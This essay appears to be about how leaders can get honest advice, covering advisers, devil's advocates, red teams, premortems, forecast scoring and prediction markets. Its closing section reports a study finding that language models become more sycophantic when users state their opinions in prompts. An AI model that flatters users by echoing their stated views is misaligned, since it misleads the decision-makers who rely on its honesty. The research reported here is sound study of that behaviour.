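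The researchers then ran seven experiments in which 802 people chose between two computer-controlled advisers over 20 rounds. One adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when ignored and faced with weak evidence, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. The second adviser was no more accurate than the first, yet people came to choose it more often in all seven experiments. In one of them, the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Pairs who could discuss the choice showed the same pattern. People were most likely to switch advisers after losing a round in which the two advisers had disagreed.

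Real advisers usually care about more than being chosen, and the trick worked less well when the evidence was strong. Still, a leader who promotes whoever was right last time may replace a flatterer with a confident contrarian. An adviser who contradicts the favoured one isn't necessarily honest, so a leader needs a longer record to tell honest advisers from contrarians.

### Why ten sources may be worth two

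Leaders often find it reassuring that many sources agree. How reassuring it should be depends on whether the sources could have been wrong separately. Suppose each of n sources makes an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

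The average of m unrelated sources would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the n sources are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more never brings the total to 2, so a leader does better with two independent sources. The same arithmetic applies to asking several AI models trained on similar text.

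Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence had almost a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had invented the story. Many of the officials who repeated it were probably honest, but their agreement added almost no evidence because they relied on the same source.

The formula covers only random errors. If ten advisers each add 10 points to a cost estimate to please the leader, their average is also 10 points too high. Adding more advisers cannot remove this shared error if they all depend on the leader. A source with a different employer and different data is therefore worth seeking, even if that source is less expert.

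### Organised disagreement

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that officials who really hold different views argue them in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate and then decides. A devil's advocate, by contrast, may not believe the case they argue. An aide, whom George called the custodian, makes sure that weaker advocates get staff and information, brings in new voices when everyone agrees too soon, and doesn't push a policy of their own.

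George thought that multiple advocacy requires three things: advocates who are roughly equal in influence, information and skill at arguing; a president who takes part; and enough time for a real debate. Leaders may lack that time in a crisis. Equality is even harder to achieve, because an adviser whom the president visibly prefers starts with more influence than the others. The foreign policy scholar I. M. Destler replied in the same journal that the method had limits and drawbacks.

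Jost's finding that countries do better in crises when their agencies can check one another fits George's proposal. But officials who constantly talk to one another also come to share errors. A leader can get some of the benefits of both checking and independence by keeping advisers apart while they form their judgements, then bringing them together.

### The order of consultation

The leader can ask a neutral question and have each adviser write down a judgement before anyone discusses it. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed why in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), in which 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate.

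The leader should hide their own view until the advisers have answered. In the earlier example of an adviser paid for matching the leader's estimate, one remark about that estimate moved the adviser's report from 40 to 56.

In the discussion, junior people should speak first and the leader last. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, already has judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the less senior, who sat on the side benches. Berndt and Holzer likewise advise leaders at the State Department to ask for their team's opinions before giving their own.

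The leader should then state a preferred plan and invite objections before deciding. This avoids the mistake of the emperor Maximilian, whose courtiers could object to his plans only once he had begun to carry them out. Advisers can still defer to the leader, but they have already written down their views, so the leader can ask what changed their minds.

Hearing from people below the top layer also helps. In the earlier example, a warning had a 33% chance of getting past five layers of management. If the leader also talks to someone who would hear of the problem directly and mention it four times out of five, the chance that at least one warning arrives rises to 87%, assuming the two routes fail independently. The leader has to start these conversations, since many employees think it wrong to go over their boss's head. Managers may resent being bypassed, and a leader who acts on one conversation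 without asking them may replace their bias with someone else's.

### Kennedy's two crises

John F. Kennedy is the standard example of a leader who learned to take advice. In April 1961 he approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The planners had excluded the CIA's own intelligence analysts to keep the plan secret. The military chiefs gave it a "fair chance" of success, and the officer who wrote that phrase later said he meant about 30%. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, opposed the plan in private memos but kept quiet in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence.

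In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy gathered a group of advisers known as the ExComm. Its members split up to develop rival plans and criticised each other's work. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. He chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis made famous the contrast with Kennedy's 1961 decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion, which Janis blamed on a close-knit group's wish to agree.

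Later evidence has made the contrast less clear. Kennedy did hear dissent in 1961, when Senator William Fulbright attacked the plan in front of him and his advisers. Roderick Kramer reviewed declassified records in 1998 and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explain the decision better than group conformity does. Kennedy had inherited the plan from Eisenhower and feared looking weak if he cancelled it, and better meetings might not have removed that fear.

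Kennedy also secretly recorded many of the 1962 meetings. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, used the tapes to argue that participants' accounts had exaggerated the ExComm's role and Robert Kennedy's restraint. The president did little to hide his views, saying on the first day that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. The debate may have helped by delaying an attack while he changed his mind, but on 27 October he was the one who pressed for a trade involving American missiles in Turkey, against the advice of most of the group. He then secretly agreed to one with only a few advisers present.

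The ExComm's members disagreed about what to do, but they all relied on the same intelligence. That intelligence greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, which was actually about 42,000, and did not establish that the troops had nuclear warheads for use against an invasion.

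## Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

Kennedy's advisers argued in 1962 because they disagreed, but a leader whose advisers all agree, or claim to, can order someone to find fault with a plan. Objections the leader asked for look less like disloyalty. The engineer who kept quiet about a risky launch might have spoken up if her boss had told her to criticise it, because finding nothing could have made her look negligent.

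In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group has this duty. A red team is an organised unit with the same duty, and in a premortem everyone in the room has it.

### Arguing against the plan

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 an official called the Promoter of the Faith argued against candidates for sainthood. Each candidate's lawyers had to answer his objections in writing. Nobody could call him impious for doubting miracles, because that was his job. Pope John Paul II removed most of this adversarial role in 1983 and went on to canonise 482 people, far more than any earlier pope. But he also wanted more saints and required fewer miracles, so the total doesn't show how many candidates the advocate had been stopping.

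In the version of devil's advocacy that management researchers test, half of a group writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half criticizes both, and the first half revises its plan until everyone can accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also reverses the assumptions, builds a rival plan on the reversed assumptions and defends it in a debate. The whole group then decides which assumptions survived and writes a plan based on them.

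Suppose a company wants to build a factory because it expects demand to grow and prices to hold. A devil's advocate might point out that the demand forecast is based on one good year. Under dialectical inquiry, the second group would have to assume flat demand and a price war, and might propose renting a factory instead. The management researcher Richard Cosier considered the requirement to propose an alternative the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without that requirement.

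In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus, using groups of business students who worked on a company's strategy. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again. A leader who chose a method by how members felt afterwards would therefore have chosen consensus.

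Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of organised conflict made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone. Consensus groups did not. Arguing seems to have helped the groups use what their members already knew.

Researchers disagree about which method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The 1986 result on assumptions was the opposite. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than either alternative,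 and participants liked it best.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the published experiments found that devil's advocacy did better than unchallenged expert advice, but the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Valacich and Schwenk, however, wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had shown benefits from both. The safest conclusion is that some organised challenge is better than none. Devil's advocacy is probably the better default, since it has stronger support and doesn't require a second plan.

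Most of this evidence comes from exercises in which judges rated the quality of a group's answer. In these exercises, nobody acted on the answer, and no participant risked a career by criticizing a boss's idea.

### When the critic doesn't mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-played dissent can replace sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others shared their preference for a low award, while a third, person B, wanted a high one. Some participants thought B was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance, were the same in both versions. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those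 who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it mattered what the devil's advocate believed. Participants in one version knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, those in another knew that the advocate did not, and those in a third did not know either way. A sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. Since this was true even when the advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, the label itself seems to explain part of the difference.

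Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who really believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that one person who challenges a unanimous majority can free others to disagree with it, even if the challenger is wrong.

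These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and did not show that anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey came closer to ordinary work by studying 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three, some of which already disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred choice.

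These findings are consistent with the earlier management experiments, which compared devil's advocacy with no organised challenge, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with a sincere opponent. A leader should therefore look for someone who has real doubts before assigning the role to someone who doesn't. But a frightened adviser with real doubts may speak only if the devil's advocate label protects them, even though it can also weaken their criticism.

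Listeners also have a good reason to discount a critic who is assigned to object. In the earlier example of a plan with a 50% chance of being good, a "no" from an honest adviser lowered the chance to 20%. A devil's advocate says "no" to every plan, so the "no" leaves it at 50%. Only the content of the objection can change it. Suppose the advocate finds a serious fault that survives checking in 60% of bad plans and 15% of good ones. Finding one lowers the chance that the plan is good to 20%, and finding none raises it to 68%. The leader should ask which objections the planners couldn't answer and ignore how many there were.

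A leader can also use the role to neutralise a real dissenter. George Ball, the US under secretary of state in Lyndon Johnson's government, opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate on the war. He regularly made his case, and they felt they had given it a fair hearing. Ball was sincere, but his objections stopped worrying anyone once everybody expected them, and the escalation continued.

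### Two very different red teams

A red team attacks a plan or judgement from an opponent's point of view. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in exercises, and intelligence agencies use them to question assessments. A 2004 US law requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that such analysis is done.

A 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists ways red teams fail. A team may not take the job seriously, or the bureaucracy may capture it. It may be too far from the decision to affect the outcome, or have so little contact with the planners that they dismiss it as a critic on the sidelines. It can also destroy trust by leaking its findings. So a red team needs enough access to understand the plan and a boss who isn't responsible for the plan. If the plan's author writes the team's appraisals, the team has the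 same reasons to flatter that person as everyone else does.

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service created a small permanent unit to argue against its own analysts. The service had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and it had explained away Egyptian troop movements as an exercise. People often call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

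Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its experienced officers criticise the analysts' papers and write opposing ones. They also examine whether sudden change is possible when nobody else sees signs of it. Their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers, so the analysts can't block them.

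The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel called the scenario imaginary. The analyst was a sincere dissenter with good evidence, yet neither the warning nor the unit prevented the surprise. The unit may still have been useful, since most of its work is secret and outsiders can't count any errors it corrected. But an organisation can evidently maintain an official sceptic for decades and still dismiss a crucial warning.

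Team B, an American exercise, was temporary and used outsiders who believed what they argued. In 1976 advisers to President Ford complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. George H. W. Bush, the CIA's director, let three outside panels study the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The best-known panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. The organisers chose its members for holding a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Its findings soon reached the press.

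Later evidence contradicted many of the panel's claims about weapons. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that this might mean the Soviet Union had already deployed one. By that reasoning, failing to find the system could not count against the panel's view.

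An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore pushed the agency towards higher estimates when its own were already too high. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet doctrine, and Warsaw Pact documents opened after the Cold War do contain plans for using nuclear weapons early in a European war. But these plans are weak evidence that Moscow wanted to start one.

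Team B meets Nemeth's test, since its members were sincere, and it had the access that the Defense Science Board recommends. Its main flaw was how the organisers chose its members. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one end of the range of opinion. Nobody set up another panel to ask whether the CIA was overestimating the threat.

### How to get the wanted answer from a red team

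A leader who wants a particular answer can get it by appointing sincere critics who already agree with it. The leader can also narrow the question, for example by letting a red team discuss how to invade a country but not whether to.

The leader can also change the rules. In 2002 the US military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He avoided radio messages that the Americans could intercept, attacked with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command. The organisers had some excuse, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train and couldn't if the game ended early. But the official report later said that the organisers had scripted the ending to guarantee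 an American victory, so the result could not show whether the American plans were any good.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

Van Riper also introduced the premortem to Jim Miller, who led an outside red team for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. Miller and Rosenblum write in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017) that the team used it in about two dozen reviews and learned something new every time.

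*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the premortem procedure. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally seem impolite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager speaks first but can't influence the others' lists, which are already written. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

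A premortem lets people criticise a plan while appearing to cooperate with the exercise. At one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had, in the imagined future, failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Few people would say that to a chief executive unasked. In another session, about software for planning air campaigns, a team member who had been silent throughout a long meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

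Klein, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment found only that people gave about 30% more reasons when they took an event as certain than when they thought it might happen. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. A team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could be trivial.

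In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. They gave 178 students a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic and compared five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott also found that confidence fell in a small experiment with 53 students. In another experiment, with 43 students, working in a group made no clear difference.

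A premortem helps a decision-maker only if it lowers her confidence more in unsound plans than in sound ones, and the experiments on confidence didn't test that. Suppose a minister approves any plan that she gives at least a 60% chance of success, and she gives 75% to both a sound plan and an unsound one. If a premortem lowers both estimates by 20 points, to 55%, she will reject the sound plan along with the unsound one.

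In an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), described by Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges knew what had gone wrong. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that used a premortem found more risks that the judges considered both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred. Army cadets also committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used premortems than when they used a standard military method, but only 52 cadets took part.

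People may also blame the imagined failure on the wrong things. Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports four experiments with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence but led them to blame outside causes such as bad luck or the weather, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. A team that fears its leader has even more reason to blame outside causes. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one cause that the team controls and one that the leader controls. Premortems also usually leave out an estimate of how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Axelrod and Page's call for advisers to consider the worst case would add that estimate.

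### What makes a leader act on criticism

A leader can change a plan more easily before announcing it, so the critic should start while people are still working on at least one alternative. A premortem held the day before an invasion can improve the medical supplies but probably won't stop the invasion. Kennedy feared looking weak if he cancelled the Bay of Pigs landing, and a red team that reported in April 1961 would have had to overcome that fear.

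The critic also needs the evidence behind the plan. The Bay of Pigs planners kept theirs from the CIA's own analysts, who might have questioned whether Cubans would rise against Castro. Without that evidence, a critic can make only general objections, which planners can dismiss as uninformed. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic", which would need the evidence too.

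Objections are harder to ignore when planners must answer them in writing. They could list each serious objection and state whether they changed the plan, found evidence against the objection or accepted the risk. But Miller and Rosenblum deliberately kept no record of their premortems. They feared that opponents inside the government would use a list of a dozen problems to kill a good plan, that the list would leak, or that officials would weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Their caution makes sense in a government full of rivals, but without a record nobody can check whether the leader responded. A short confidential answer, sent to the critic and one official outside the project, would reduce the risk of a leak and still leave some evidence.

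The penalty for criticism can come late. A leader can thank a red team in the meeting and pass over its members for promotion a year later, and the next team will learn that criticism can hurt their careers. Rotating the job makes it harder for anyone to get a reputation as a troublemaker, but members who expect to return to the planners' department may go easy on the planners. The leader could have someone outside that department decide the members' next posting.

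## Scoring advisers on accuracy

A critic whose next posting doesn't depend on the planners can speak freely, but may still be wrong. A leader can find out who is usually right by asking advisers for probabilities and grading their forecasts after the events. The leader's opinion then matters less, because the grades depend on what happened.

### Why honesty gets the best score

The usual grade for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

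Suppose an adviser thinks a bill has a 30% chance of passing, and the minister hopes to hear 80%. The adviser's expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21 for reporting 30%, and

0.3 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.46 for reporting 80%.

The difference, 0.25, is (0.8 − 0.3)². Whatever the adviser believes, a false report raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from that belief, so the honest report always minimizes that penalty. Simpler formulas can lack this property. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 0%, so the adviser would do best to claim he was certain when he wasn't.

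An accuracy penalty deters flattery only if it outweighs what the adviser gains from the leader's favour. Suppose each full point of penalty costs the adviser $10,000. If he believes the chance is 30%, reporting 80% costs him $2,500 on average, and he will still do it if he expects the minister's gratitude to be worth $3,000. Small exaggerations are harder to deter because the penalty for them is tiny. If every extra percentage point of optimism earns $20 of goodwill, the adviser does best to report 40%, which earns $200 and costs $100. Making the penalty ten times larger would shrink the exaggeration from ten percentage points to one.

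A leader also needs enough forecasts to tell the two kinds of adviser apart. On a single question like this one, the adviser who says 80% will outscore an honest colleague 30% of the time. Over 20 similar but unrelated questions, the flatterer will finish ahead about once in 200 times. But if the flatterer says only 40%, the honest adviser needs about 230 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Few ministers' aides make that many forecasts in a career. The advisers must also answer the same questions, because even an honest forecaster's score depends on the events being forecast, averaging 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.09 on events that are 90% likely.

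### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from political experts and found that few did better than simple statistical rules. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers led a team in a tournament for forecasting world events, run by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and received Brier scores. The team won with the help of its best performers, a small group it called superforecasters.

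Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters predicted which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Scores can therefore identify people worth listening to, who may not be the highest-ranking. But the forecasters were volunteers with no boss to please, so the study didn't test whether scoring would make a frightened official more honest.

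### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market lets employees profit by correcting a flattering forecast. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, $1 if a product launches on time, so its price is a rough probability of that happening. If the price is 80 cents and an engineer thinks the chance is 30%, she can sell the contract and expect to make 50 cents. Her sale lowers the price, and she doesn't have to tell her boss that the project will probably be late. But if managers can see who made each trade, she may still be afraid to sell.

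*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company called Firm X. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' experts. Because this measure squares each error, a 25% reduction means the typical error was about 13% smaller.

A working version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), compares Ford's market with a strong benchmark, the weekly vehicle sales forecasts that the company's specialists had long made for planning production. The market's squared error was about 25% lower, but with only 78 forecasts this could have been chance (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Firm X had a statistically clearer advantage, but over rougher estimates that experts had made while setting up the markets.

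Prices in Google's prediction markets were too favourable to the company. The bias was concentrated in markets on whether projects would finish on time, where a price of 50% should have been closer to 26%. Markets on demand and product quality showed no reliable optimism, and those on outside news were slightly pessimistic. The working version also found overoptimism at Ford, in markets on which new features focus groups would like. Betting on a good result in those markets always meant buying, so the cause could have been a general preference for buying.

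Employees could influence whether projects finished on time, so they may have bet on success to impress management. People working on a project, and their friends, traded more optimistically than others. But new employees were also unusually optimistic, and prices for good outcomes rose by three or four points the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price. A change of mood explains that price rise better than an attempt to impress management. More experienced and successful traders bet against the bias, and it had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied. They would have had no reason to bet against it if they had been given a bonus for agreeing with the leader.

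One Google executive took a bad forecast well. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior manager, and traders expected it to fail again. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," he joked at a staff meeting. Managers changed their plans for the new team and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. They suggest that executives may prefer a vaguer measure of performance when they expect to do badly. They also give more innocent explanations, such as the legal problems that arise when employees learn of a failure before shareholders do.

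Other managers had little use for better forecasts. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes the company's second internal market, which he launched in 2020. Most managers who forecast Google's need for computers accepted that the market would improve their accuracy, but their own incentives were to make the process transparent and easy to adjust. Earlier, at the self-driving car company Waymo, a vice-president had told Schwarz that sharing safety forecasts would help divisions communicate, but that his own division aimed to restrict such information.

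### AI forecasters

A leader can now also get scored forecasts from AI systems outside the staff. Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI models took the top two places. Both are press accounts of a single contest, and luck affects the results of any contest. Two weeks before the contest ended, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compared such results to exhibition matches.

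Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. The small gap doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, and four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a leader should choose AI forecasters by their record rather than consult as many as possible.

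Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If a leader can get a comparable forecast cheaply and privately, they have a figure that no subordinate has adjusted. When the staff say 80% and the outside forecast is 35%, the leader can ask them to explain the difference. They may have a good answer, because they know things that an outside forecaster doesn't.

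However, a system's tournament record comes from neutral questions, so it doesn't show how accurate the system would be if a president asked when his successful offensive would end.

### When nobody will ever know the answer

No event settles whether a strategy is wise or whether staff trust the chief executive. For questions like these, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it proves more common than people predicted:

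score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is geometric. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Honest answers score better because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose employees know that either 60% or 20% of them doubt a plan, and consider both equally likely. An employee who has doubts should think it 75% likely that the figure is 60%, and predict that half the staff have doubts. One without doubts should predict a third. The average prediction therefore falls between a third and a half, so if the figure is 60%, doubt is more common than predicted. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

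| Answer | If 60% have doubts | If 20% have doubts |
|---|---|---|
| "I doubt the plan" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| "I don't doubt it" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

The doubter, who thinks the first column is 75% likely, expects to score 0.11 by admitting the doubt and −0.19 by hiding it. An employee without doubts also does better by being honest. The person running the survey doesn't need to know how common doubt is or what employees believed beforehand.

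The method requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, care about their scores and expect one another to be honest. A cabinet of twelve rivals meets few of these conditions. The method also rewards honesty, not accuracy, so if most of the staff are sincerely wrong, its results will be wrong too.

Respondents can also collude. They could all agree to say that they don't doubt the plan, while predicting that only half will say so. Their answer would then be twice as common as predicted, which gives each of them a score of 0.69. If predictions count half as much as answers, the poor prediction lowers that score by 0.35, which still leaves more than an honest doubter could expect. Giving predictions full weight removes the gain from this scheme, because the group's scores then always add up to zero. But people who fear the leader could still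 agree to hide their doubts.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking survey respondents what they recognised. It is much easier to admit not recognising something than to tell a president you don't trust his plan.

### What a good record can hide

The Brier score does little to deter an adviser from understating the chance of a rare disaster, which is the lie that matters most to a leader who faces one. In an earlier example, a rational sycophant put a disaster at 2% when its real chance was 10%. This adds only 0.0064 to the expected penalty, about a fortieth of what reporting a 30% chance as 80% adds. Until a disaster happens, the sycophant also has a better score than an adviser who honestly says 10%.

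A logarithmic score, which assigns a penalty of −ln(p) when an event with stated probability p occurs, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With this score, understating the probability of the disaster adds about a seventh as much penalty as reporting 30% as 80%. But the penalty still comes after the damage. The leader could learn sooner by asking about more frequent warning signs, such as whether the next test will find worn seals.

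Forecasts about rejected options are never scored. Suppose an adviser privately gives a plan a 70% chance of success but tells the leader 20%, and the leader drops it. Nobody will find out that the adviser was wrong, and the adviser avoids any penalty. An honest 70% might have led the leader to go ahead, with an expected penalty of 0.21. Scoring can therefore make advisers too pessimistic, although it also discourages flattery about plans the leader adopts.

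Prediction markets usually handle this by cancelling all trades if the leader doesn't choose the option. Ford avoided the problem by showing every proposed car feature to focus groups, however badly traders expected it to do. A government can't test wars this way, but it can ask about facts that will emerge whichever option it chooses, such as how many troops a neighbour will have mobilised by June.

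A forecast of what will follow a decision may score well on accuracy without measuring the decision's effect. A president is more likely to order a strike when war is already close, so war may be more common after strikes even if striking makes it less likely. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this happens, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

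The leader also chooses the questions. Advisers could have accurately forecast how fast Russian columns would reach Kyiv without ever being asked whether Ukrainians would resist. Google's markets covered more than 60% of its quarterly objectives but left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A leader may also be able to influence the score if he can dismiss the official who publishes the results, as Trump did with the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone outside the leader's control should therefore write some of the questions and judge the outcomes.

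Because outcomes reveal so little in these cases, a leader may want to judge the adviser's reasoning too. Luck can make a well-argued forecast fail or a careless one succeed. But if the leader decides which reasoning is good, advisers again have an incentive to argue for what the leader already believes, which is the problem Prendergast described in his work on yes men.

The leader can limit this by having outsiders grade the memos before the outcome is known, without telling them who wrote each memo or what the leader thinks. Some checks hardly depend on opinion, such as whether a memo mentions the main evidence against its conclusion. The graders must still judge how much weight that evidence deserves, and they may have biases of their own. On questions that get an answer, the leader can compare the grades with the Brier scores. If the memos with the best grades don't come with better forecasts,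 the graders are probably rewarding something other than good reasoning, perhaps agreement with their own views.

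## Getting honest advice from an AI model

A leader can hide an opinion from a language model by leaving it out of the prompt, which takes less organisation than hiding it from a panel of graders. Many leaders now have reason to do so. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for executives, cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions.

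### Asking instead of telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy. The team took 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten assertions of the same claim or its opposite. Some were plain statements, and others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "the user believes" or "the user is convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two of those models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

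Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among assertions, going from a plain statement to a belief multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 2.4, but going from a belief to a conviction multiplied them by only 1.1. Writing "I" instead of "the user" multiplied them by about 1.2. A leader therefore gains little by softening "I am convinced" to "I believe", because most of the increase comes from mentioning an opinion at all.

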